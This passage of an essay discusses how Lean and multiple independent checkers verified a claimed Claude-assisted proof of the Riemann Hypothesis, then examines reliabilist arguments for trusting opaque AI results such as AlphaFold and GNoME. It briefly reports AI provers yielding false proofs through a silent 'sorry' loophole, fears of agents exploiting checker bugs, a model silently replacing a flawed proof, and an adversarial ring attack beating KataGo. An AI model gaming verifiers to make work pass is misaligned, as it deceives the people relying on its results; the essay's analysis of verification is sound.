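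A *proof assistant* is a program that fills in most of those steps and checks them all. Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, and its shared library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib. Lean's logic differs from Hilbert's, but checking a proof is just as mechanical. This is a Lean proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²:

```
def oddSum : ℕ → ℕ
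  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq_square (n : ℕ) : oddSum n = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [oddSum, ih]
    ring
```

The first three lines define the sum. With no odd numbers it is 0, and each step adds the next odd number, 2*n* + 1. The line beginning with "theorem" states the result, and the rest proves it by induction. For *n* = 0, both sides are 0. For *n* + 1, the proof assumes that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² (labeled "ih"). It uses the definition to write the new sum as the previous sum plus 2*n* + 1, then replaces the previous sum with *n*², which leaves *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². The command "ring", an automatic routine for algebra, proves this equation.

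Nobody has to trust "ring" or the other commands. A large program called the elaborator runs them and produces a complete proof in Lean's basic logic. A far smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks that proof. In Lean, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel uses fixed rules to work out the expression's type, then compares it with the statement. If a bug in "ring" led to a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it.

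The kernel also needs axioms to start from, and most of Mathlib rests on three standard ones: that two statements are equal if each implies the other, a rule for treating equivalent objects as the same, and the axiom of choice. A user can add further axioms, including false ones, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that a user who has no proof of some step can write "sorry" and carry on. The command also reveals these gaps.

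In 2025 this command would have exposed some false proofs from DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system. Niels Voss recalls the episode in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users started by Rute (2025). In an old version of Lean, another command sometimes inserted "sorry" without a warning when it failed to find a proof, and the false proofs relied on this.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

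Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, yet this Lean proof appears to refute it:

```
theorem fermat_was_wrong :
    ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n :=
  ⟨0, 1, 1, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

The statement is that suitable numbers exist, and the proof gives an example, 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The proof is correct, but the statement omits the condition that the numbers must be positive, and Lean's natural numbers include 0. The name "fermat_was_wrong" has no effect on the check.

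The mistake here is easy to spot, but it would be much harder to find in a statement that depends on hundreds of definitions, each of which could contain a similar slip. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could "hack" mathematics by subtly altering a key definition in a library such as Mathlib.

One safeguard is to have a trusted person other than the prover write the statement in a *challenge file*, with "sorry" in place of the proof. A program called Comparator then checks that a submission proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. In December 2025, Rute doubted that Comparator was ready for serious use. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where people could paste a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and learn whether it was valid. Less than a year later, Lean users had such a proof to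 check.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

For many values of *s*, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number *s* except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

Alpöge's release on 20 November consisted of a four-page explanation and about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he left out a written proof because it would have been unreadable. He spoke of a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, though he later apologised for a joke about that figure. He also acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", so other mathematicians had only the Lean code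 to judge.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Buzzard's list begins with whether the formal statement is correct. Alpöge didn't write it himself, because Mathlib already had one:

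```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1.

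A reader also needs to know that "riemannZeta" is Riemann's function. Loeffler and Stoll describe how mathematicians built this part of Mathlib, which contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum wherever the sum converges and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so if the definition were wrong at any point other than 1, at least one of these proofs would have failed.

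Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Rute notes that AI-written proofs often fail at this stage. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same *export file*, a bare record of the finished proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rebuilt the library on an isolated system and got a file that matched byte for byte. He also published a detailed log of the checks. Xataka reports that he told *Scientific American* the probability of something being wrong was approximately zero.

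The code could still have proved something other than Mathlib's statement. Community members therefore wrote a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found an exact match.

Buzzard's remaining question is whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean. Lean's own kernel accepted the export file. So did con-leche, the related program con-ron, and several checkers that outside developers wrote in different programming languages. One of these, nanoda, took 28 minutes using 80 parallel threads. The testers ran these checkers on the export file, so any malicious code hidden in the original library could not interfere. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

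The joint statement certifies only the original Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns a family of similar functions. That claim needs its own formal statement, whose definitions people have to examine separately.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026). The institute says any award must wait until formal verification is complete. Under its published rules, a solution must also appear in a recognised outlet and then gain general acceptance among mathematicians over at least two years. Code on a personal website may not count as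 publication.

The proof may become easier to read. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team reduced it to about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in 26 days instead of 16 years. Lean code written by AI is often extremely long (Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has some 14 million lines), so the length of Alpöge's library is a poor guide to how complicated the underlying argument is.

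### Bugs in the checkers

All this depends on the checkers, and programmers found serious bugs in them in 2026. A bug is serious if it lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, because every other statement then follows by ordinary logic. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that such bugs had been very rare for years. Then AI models became good at finding them, and there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, independent Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

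People also began to worry that an AI agent told to prove something difficult might find it easier to exploit a bug. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, has not seen an agent do this unless someone explicitly asked it to, and he dismisses the reports he has seen as publicity stunts. But a stunt can still reveal a real weakness. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a widely publicised disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in arithmetic. The paper adds that nanoda missed the errors because it had the same blind spot as the kernel.

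A second checker is less useful than it looks if it shares errors with the first. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a thousand bad proofs. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one bad proof in a million. If half of each checker's errors come from a shared blind spot, both will accept about one in two thousand.

Lean's developers responded by simplifying its logic and encouraging people to write more checkers. There are now 36 in a public collection. Breitner thought the real solution was a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. In July 2026 he asked Claude to build one that would use set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify each of its steps. The program treated every Lean expression as a set. When it concluded that an expression had a certain type, it also had to prove that the corresponding set belonged to the set for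 that type. This worked on a large part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made the checker too slow, and he abandoned it.

The assurance for con-leche comes from one general proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. This approach also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed even if implemented perfectly. In the nanoda case, two separate programs failed because they shared a flaw. The soundness proof rules out such errors in con-leche, regardless of bugs in other checkers.

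### What still has to be trusted

Anyone who believes the Riemann Hypothesis because of these checks must still accept the things in this table.

| What has to be true | Grounds for believing it | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement means what Riemann's did | Experts have examined it, and Mathlib proves properties that only the zeta function has | A valid proof of a different statement |
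| Set theory contains no contradiction | Mathematicians have used it for over a century without finding one | Formal proofs of false statements |
| At least one of the checkers is sound | Several programs agree, and two come with soundness proofs | Every checker accepts the same faulty proof |
| The computers ran that checker correctly | Many people ran the checks on different machines | A hardware or system fault goes unnoticed |
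| People reported the results honestly | The files are public, so anyone can repeat the checks | False reports of success |

Set theory has to be on the list because, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The proof that con-leche is sound therefore assumes that set theory is consistent. That proof is also formal, so people must check it with another program.

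Nobody needs to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, because the check would give the same answer whoever had supplied the proof, as with the factors of RSA-260. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a proof checker applies fixed logical rules while a language model works statistically, so this is not really one AI checking another's work.

The remaining grounds for doubt are small and specific. The main one left for people to judge is what the statement means, since it is a few lines long but depends on many definitions in Mathlib. Tymoczko was right that belief in such a theorem depends partly on evidence about machines. But the evidence here is far stronger than it was for the original four-colour program, and arguably stronger than the judgement of a panel of referees who are 99 per cent sure.

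### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code for an earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether a smooth flow that follows these equations can *blow up*, or break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The institute's official description of the problem allows such a force.

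Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen investigated whether the Lean code shows that the paper is correct. Their *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) begins with a much simpler example. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, with an incorrect proof, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid formal proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original argument was sound.

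Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function. For derivatives up to order *m*, the paper requires information about the input's derivatives up to order *m* + 4, but the matching Lean theorem requires it up to order *m* + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more. The researchers attribute the difference to the two proofs using different infinite series. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument.

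They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the code does not guarantee that the paper's lemmas and arguments are correct, so referees still need to read the paper as they would any other. This matters because other mathematicians may want to reuse a lemma that only the paper states.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Someone could still translate a particular paper faithfully, or compare the paper with its Lean version line by line.

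Alpöge's proof doesn't have this problem yet because it has no written explanation. When somebody writes one, mathematicians will have to check it too, because the Lean code verifies only the theorem.

Mathematicians were cautious about the Navier–Stokes result at first. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". By late November, HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quoted Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, as saying that Navier–Stokes had been solved. But Hindustan Times still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only prize problem solved.

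### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton report that only 162 of the manuscripts, or 22 per cent, came with proofs checked in Lean, and that OpenAI soon withdrew and revised several because of errors. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, later put the number of manuscripts at 719.

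For the other 560 or so, a mathematician has to read an argument in ordinary language and decide whether it is right. For the 162, somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, which can be much harder than it was for the Riemann Hypothesis. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow wrote that even with a cooperative author, the average referee would find it very hard to tell whether a theorem in Lean matches the one in a preprint. He therefore suggested starting with well-known open problems.

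*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists projects by other people that have rerun OpenAI's Lean proofs, compared their statements with the manuscripts or written independent formal proofs. Kontorovich, for example, wrote a direct Lean proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 11/12. The same paper shows how easy it is to overestimate what a Lean proof establishes. The Calderón problem asks whether measurements at an object's surface reveal how well its interior conducts electricity. OpenAI's formal proof covers a case where they do not, and it does not include the uniqueness theorem for smooth materials that the 2026 paper proves.

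### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

DeMillo and Lipton think that checking proofs in Lean misses what makes mathematics trustworthy. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read its proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it elsewhere. On this view, readers are what makes a proof trustworthy, so an unreadable proof cannot be. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) notes that many people think the success of proof assistants refuted this argument, but the three did not claim that mechanical checking fails.

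DeMillo and Lipton raise three objections in response to OpenAI's manuscripts. The first concerns *specification*, the translation of a mathematical question into a formal statement. Their example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. Mathematicians accepted proofs of it, but the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. They took about a century to work out which solids the formula applies to. A program can check a proof about a defined class of solids, but not whether that is the class people had in mind.

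*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* explains why automation can't remove this difficulty entirely. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question, and then someone would have to check that version. Eventually a person must judge that the formal words mean the right thing.

People had already made that judgement for the Riemann Hypothesis. The statement is short, experts examined it before there was a proof, and Mathlib's theorems about the zeta function test the definition the statement uses. Euler's formula caused trouble largely because nobody had written down a precise definition of a solid, which Lean would have required from the start. The objection is much stronger against hundreds of new results with unfamiliar definitions. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), which describes one large AI-assisted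 project, reports that such projects are now too big for one person to read and check.

The second objection is that checking leads to a regress. DeMillo and Lipton say that to accept one of OpenAI's formal proofs, a mathematician must trust the language model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, Lean's kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system underneath. They cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert malicious code that appears nowhere in the source code. They also warn that if one false lemma entered a shared library, people could use it to prove anything.

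Their list is too long, since nobody has to trust the model's reasoning or its translation of the proof. If either is faulty, the result should fail the check. Using several checkers, written in different languages and run on different machines, reduces the trust needed in the rest of the list, because a fault would have to affect all of them to go unnoticed. The export file includes every lemma the proof uses, so the checkers also recheck the relevant parts of Mathlib. DeMillo and Lipton are right that some trust remains, and that the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page goes too far. But human refereeing also requires trust in the referee's competence and care. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal checkers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, and the Riemann Hypothesis is strong evidence against that.

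The last objection, from *utility*, would apply even if the statement and the checkers were perfect. If nobody can read a proof, mathematicians learn only that the theorem has a valid proof. DeMillo and Lipton say a proof's usefulness is "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. That is an exaggeration, because other researchers have already used OpenAI's formal results in further Lean proofs, and large parts of number theory rest on the assumption that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. But DeMillo and Lipton also propose a test that an unread proof would fail. They want AI companies to choose one theorem and present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, with a speaker who can explain the argument and answer the audience's questions. By his own account in November, Alpöge could not yet have done that for all of his proof.

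## Is a good track record enough to believe an unexplained result?

A proof checker can go through every step of a formal proof, so people can accept the proof without knowing its author's track record. Most predictions in the AlphaFold Database have had no such check. A biologist who believes one of them relies on AlphaFold's record on other proteins, and cannot follow how the network reached the prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether that record is a good enough reason to believe it.

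### Believing what works

People believe many things they can't explain because the source has a good track record. Doctors recommended aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and their patients were surely right to expect it to ease a headache. Eyesight is an even better example. People can tell by looking that it is raining, even though for most of history nobody knew how the eye forms an image, and most people still can't say what the brain does with it.

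Explanations can't justify every belief, because they need support too. Vane's explanation of how aspirin works rests on experiments, and the experimenters had to trust their eyes and memories when they recorded the results. At some point people have to rely on a process because it works.

*Reliabilism* makes this into a theory of justified belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces it to a 1979 paper by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Two critics, Conee and Feldman, describe it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* as the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from a bad machine is just luck.

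On this view, the believer doesn't need to know why the process is reliable, or even that it is. A small child who sees a dog is justified in believing there is a dog, even though she has never thought about whether her eyes work.

### Reliability indicators

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this idea to computer simulations, which Humphreys had argued are essentially opaque. Under the paper's *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, even though nobody can follow all its steps.

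But Durán and Formanek don't think scientists can be as carefree as the child. Scientists who claim that a simulation is reliable must give reasons and be able to defend the methods behind those reasons. Suppose a simulation of how cities become segregated begins by placing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, the result is worthless, however good the rest of the program is. So the generator needs testing as well, and the test itself may need testing too. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

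They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that haven't.
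- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible.

As an example of robustness, they cite a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people through a detailed model of Italian households and workplaces, while the other assumed that everyone in a region mixed evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the simpler one 5 to 10 per cent more of the population was infected. The timing of the peak therefore doesn't seem to depend on the details of who meets whom, although the size of the epidemic does.

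Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence on its own, because experts can have idiosyncratic opinions. But they expect it to matter more in climate science, where there is less data to compare with.

A neural network has no equations describing its target to verify, so this list had to be changed to cover machine learning. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts the indicators into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific concepts and theories built into it, and the scrutiny of its results by scientists and the public. He also distinguishes reliability from a track record. A reliable system *would* usually be right over an appropriate range of cases if they came up. Past results are evidence of reliability, but an unreliable system could still have a perfect record.

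Durán uses a notorious network from 2016 to show why good performance isn't enough. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it hadn't just memorised the photographs. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

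Durán objects that the network has no connection to what psychologists and sociologists know about crime, but aspirin also lacked a theory for decades, so that can't be the whole problem. A more basic fault is that the tests could not show what the network had learned. Shuffling the labels rules out memorisation, but not the possibility that the two groups of photographs differed in lighting, clothing or expression. The labels also recorded whom the police wanted and the courts convicted, which is not the same as who commits crimes. With a theory, the researchers would have had reason to suspect such a high score.

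A correct prediction can still mislead its users. Durán describes a network that estimated the risk to patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The statistics were accurate, but only because hospitals treat asthmatic patients differently. Doctors had assumed that the network was comparing patients who receive the same care. If a hospital had relied on this rating and sent asthmatic patients home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

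Computational reliabilism gives scientists a sensible list of indicators to check, but Durán offers no rule for weighing them against one another. Buijsman and Durán also acknowledge that the account doesn't determine the range of cases in which a model is reliable. That range is often the most important thing to know when deciding whether to believe a particular prediction.

### What 300 correct answers show

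Suppose researchers check 300 of a system's answers and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about once in twenty tries, so the true rate is probably lower. A statistical shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the error rate below 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence, after *n* cases without an error.

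This is good evidence, but it has limits even when everything goes well. An error rate of just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly two million wrong entries in a database of 200 million. To lower the bound on the error rate to one in 10,000, the researchers would have to check 30,000 cases without finding a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 cases are a random sample of those the system will be used on. Suppose 80 per cent of its future cases are familiar and it makes no errors on them, while the other 20 per cent are unfamiliar and it gets 30 per cent of them wrong. Its overall error rate is then 6 per cent. A random sample of 300 would contain about 18 errors, but if the researchers could check only familiar cases, they would find none and conclude that the rate was below 1 per cent. CASP has a similar weakness, because it can test AlphaFold only on proteins whose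 structures laboratories manage to measure.

Philosophers call the general version of this difficulty the *generality problem*. Any belief comes from a process that belongs to many types at once, and these types can differ in reliability. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of believing that one is looking at a computer. The process behind that belief counts as vision, as vision in good conditions, and as vision in good conditions at this exact place and time. A very broad type groups together cases that differ in important ways, but the narrowest type contains only one case, so it is either always right or always wrong.

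An AlphaFold prediction can belong to several classes at once, such as all AlphaFold predictions, predictions for single proteins, and predictions with a confidence score (pLDDT) above 90. The protein may also be a fold-switching one, and for those proteins the most confident predictions were usually wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *global* reliability, across all or many uses of a method, from *local* reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. Published accuracy figures are usually global, but a biologist with one protein needs to know the local reliability. The best available estimate comes from the narrowest class that still has enough checked cases, though nobody can be sure that this class accounts for everything that affects reliability.

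### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Given its record against people, anyone would expect it to win.

A team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained another program solely to beat KataGo. By 2023 it was winning more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

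KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested this defense and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring trick.

KataGo had won an enormous number of games, but strong players had no reason to try such an odd strategy. Its record was good evidence of how it would do against ordinary opponents, but almost none of how it would do against one looking for its mistakes. AlphaFold has no such opponent, but researchers in biology can search for a program's mistakes by accident. This happens when they have a program search millions of possible molecules for the one with the best predicted score. The search favours molecules that really are good, but also those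 whose scores are too high because of an error. The winner is therefore more likely than a molecule picked at random to have a score that is too high.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys has argued that counting errors isn't enough, because one very bad error may be a reason to stop regarding a system as reliable even if it hardly changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. The software came from the Ariane 4, which flew differently and had never produced such a large number. Judged only by how often it had worked, the software was reliable before that launch.

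Durán replies that the right response depends on the kind of error. If the system repeats a serious error when run again under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic, whereas a random glitch may be bad luck and no reason to give up on the system. This test is less useful for a trained neural network, which often repeats its mistakes.

He suggests that when a system fails because conditions have changed, we should suspend belief in it until they change back. We can reliably recognise a barn by sight on a clear day but not in fog, and nobody concludes from a foggy day that they should never trust their eyes again. This advice is sensible when people can tell that conditions have changed, but AlphaFold gives no warning when a protein is a fold switcher.

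The remaining case Durán considers is an error that gets through because nobody thought to include a check for it. The American system NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán relies on doctors and other experts to catch such errors by examining critical cases. That can work when the expert can recognize the right answer, as a doctor can by asking the patient about her pets.

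Humphreys's objection doesn't separate how likely an answer is to be right from how sure people should be before they act on it. The seriousness of an error affects the second but not the first. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 cases, a particular answer is equally likely to be right whether an error would waste an afternoon or send someone to prison. But a bizarre error can be evidence of more errors to come if it reveals that the system doesn't work the way people had assumed, as the KataGo defeats did.

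### When real finds are rare

A system can be right about nearly every case it examines and still be wrong about most of the discoveries it reports. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 10 work. A system that flags 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 5 per cent of the rest would flag 9 that work and about 50 that don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
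| Drug works | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Drug doesn't work | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

The system classifies about 95 per cent of the candidates correctly, but only 9 of the 59 or so that it flags are real, which is about 15 per cent. If half of the 1,000 candidates had been real, it would have flagged 450 real ones and 25 false ones, and about 95 per cent of its finds would have been real. A track record on one collection of candidates therefore may not hold for another. With only 10 real candidates in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half of the finds to be real.

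A 15 per cent success rate is useful to a laboratory that can test all 59 flagged candidates, because it will find nine working drugs with about a seventeenth of the experiments. The rate is too low to justify announcing the candidates as new drugs without testing them, since 50 of the 59 would not work.

### New materials, or old ones?

Materials scientists argued about announcements of this kind after Google DeepMind presented GNoME in November 2023. GNoME is a neural network that predicts which crystals are stable, meaning that they can't lower their energy by breaking down into other known compounds. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and singled out about 380,000 as the most stable. Researchers elsewhere had independently made 736 of the structures.

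The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and in 2024 reported little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They noted that many contained rare radioactive elements, which makes practical use unlikely. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of structures that others had made. Both sides could be right, because they disagreed partly about what counts as a discovery. GNoME's calculations are evidence that a crystal would be stable, but not that anyone can make it or that it would be useful.

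The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was supposed to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. Its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and identified the products from their X-ray patterns with little human help.

A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop went through the X-ray data by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The software had fitted many of the patterns badly. It had also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known, disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a human could analyse the data better, but defended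 the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

If the critics are right, the scoring was as much at fault as the chemistry. The A-Lab's success rate was 41 in 58, but its own software decided what counted as a success. Without an independent check, such a record shows only how often the results passed the system's own test.

### Using results as suggestions

The philosopher Eamon Duede avoids much of this trouble by asking what scientists do with an opaque result. If they present it as a finding, they have to justify it, and not being able to follow the network's reasoning is an obstacle. But if they only use it to suggest a hypothesis, which they then test or prove by other means, the network's reasoning doesn't matter. Philosophers of science have long distinguished between how people come up with an idea and what justifies it. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream,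 for example, can justify it by experiment without showing that the dream was reliable.

One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot both by geometric quantities, which measure the space around it, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the *signature*. They suspected the two kinds were related but didn't know how. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, much better than chance. They then found that three of those quantities affected its predictions far more than the rest.

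The mathematicians combined these three quantities into a new one, which they called the *natural slope*, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples, revised the guess, and then proved the revised version. The proof doesn't mention the network, so the theorem would be just as certain if the network turned out to have been full of errors.

Duede's other case concerns aftershocks. Seismologists had a theory of where aftershocks strike following a large earthquake, but it did little better than guesswork, scoring 0.583 on the scale that Wu and Zhang used. Researchers divided the affected areas into blocks 5 kilometres across and trained a network to predict which would have an aftershock in the following year. The network scored 0.85, which showed that there was a pattern a better theory could capture. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities,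 which seismologists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. An improved theory based on these quantities has to be supported by its own evidence.

The aftershock network turned out to be unnecessary as well as opaque. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its score with a formula with only two fitted numbers. This doesn't weaken Duede's argument, since a suggestion can be useful even if there was an easier way to get it. But their result is a reason to try a simple method before concluding that only an opaque one can find the pattern.

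Duede's approach also suits the laboratory with 59 flagged drugs, which can tolerate being wrong about 50 of them because it will test them all. The track record still matters, because it determines how many tests the laboratory will waste, but nobody has to believe an untested result. The approach doesn't help when people use a result without testing it. Nobody can test a climate projection for 2100 in time, and biologists take many of AlphaFold's structures from the database because they don't want to measure them.

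### Do AlphaFold's predictions count as knowledge?

Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that this practice forces philosophers to give up one of three plausible claims. The first is that AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge. The second is that an untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge. The third is that scientific knowledge can't be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to access it.

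The claims conflict because nobody has a general theory of how proteins fold. If AlphaFold's untested predictions are knowledge, they must follow from a principle that is also knowledge. The only candidate is what the network has learned, which no human can access.

The simplest response is that AlphaFold doesn't produce knowledge because its untested predictions are hypotheses, as Terwilliger and colleagues call them. Zakharova replies that this changes only the label, because scientists use predicted and measured structures in the same way, and both can be wrong. But careful scientists measure details such as the position of a side chain before relying on them, so "hypothesis" fits predictions of these details well. The label is less convincing for the overall fold of an ordinary protein with many known relatives, which the best programs in CASP16 predicted correctly every time.

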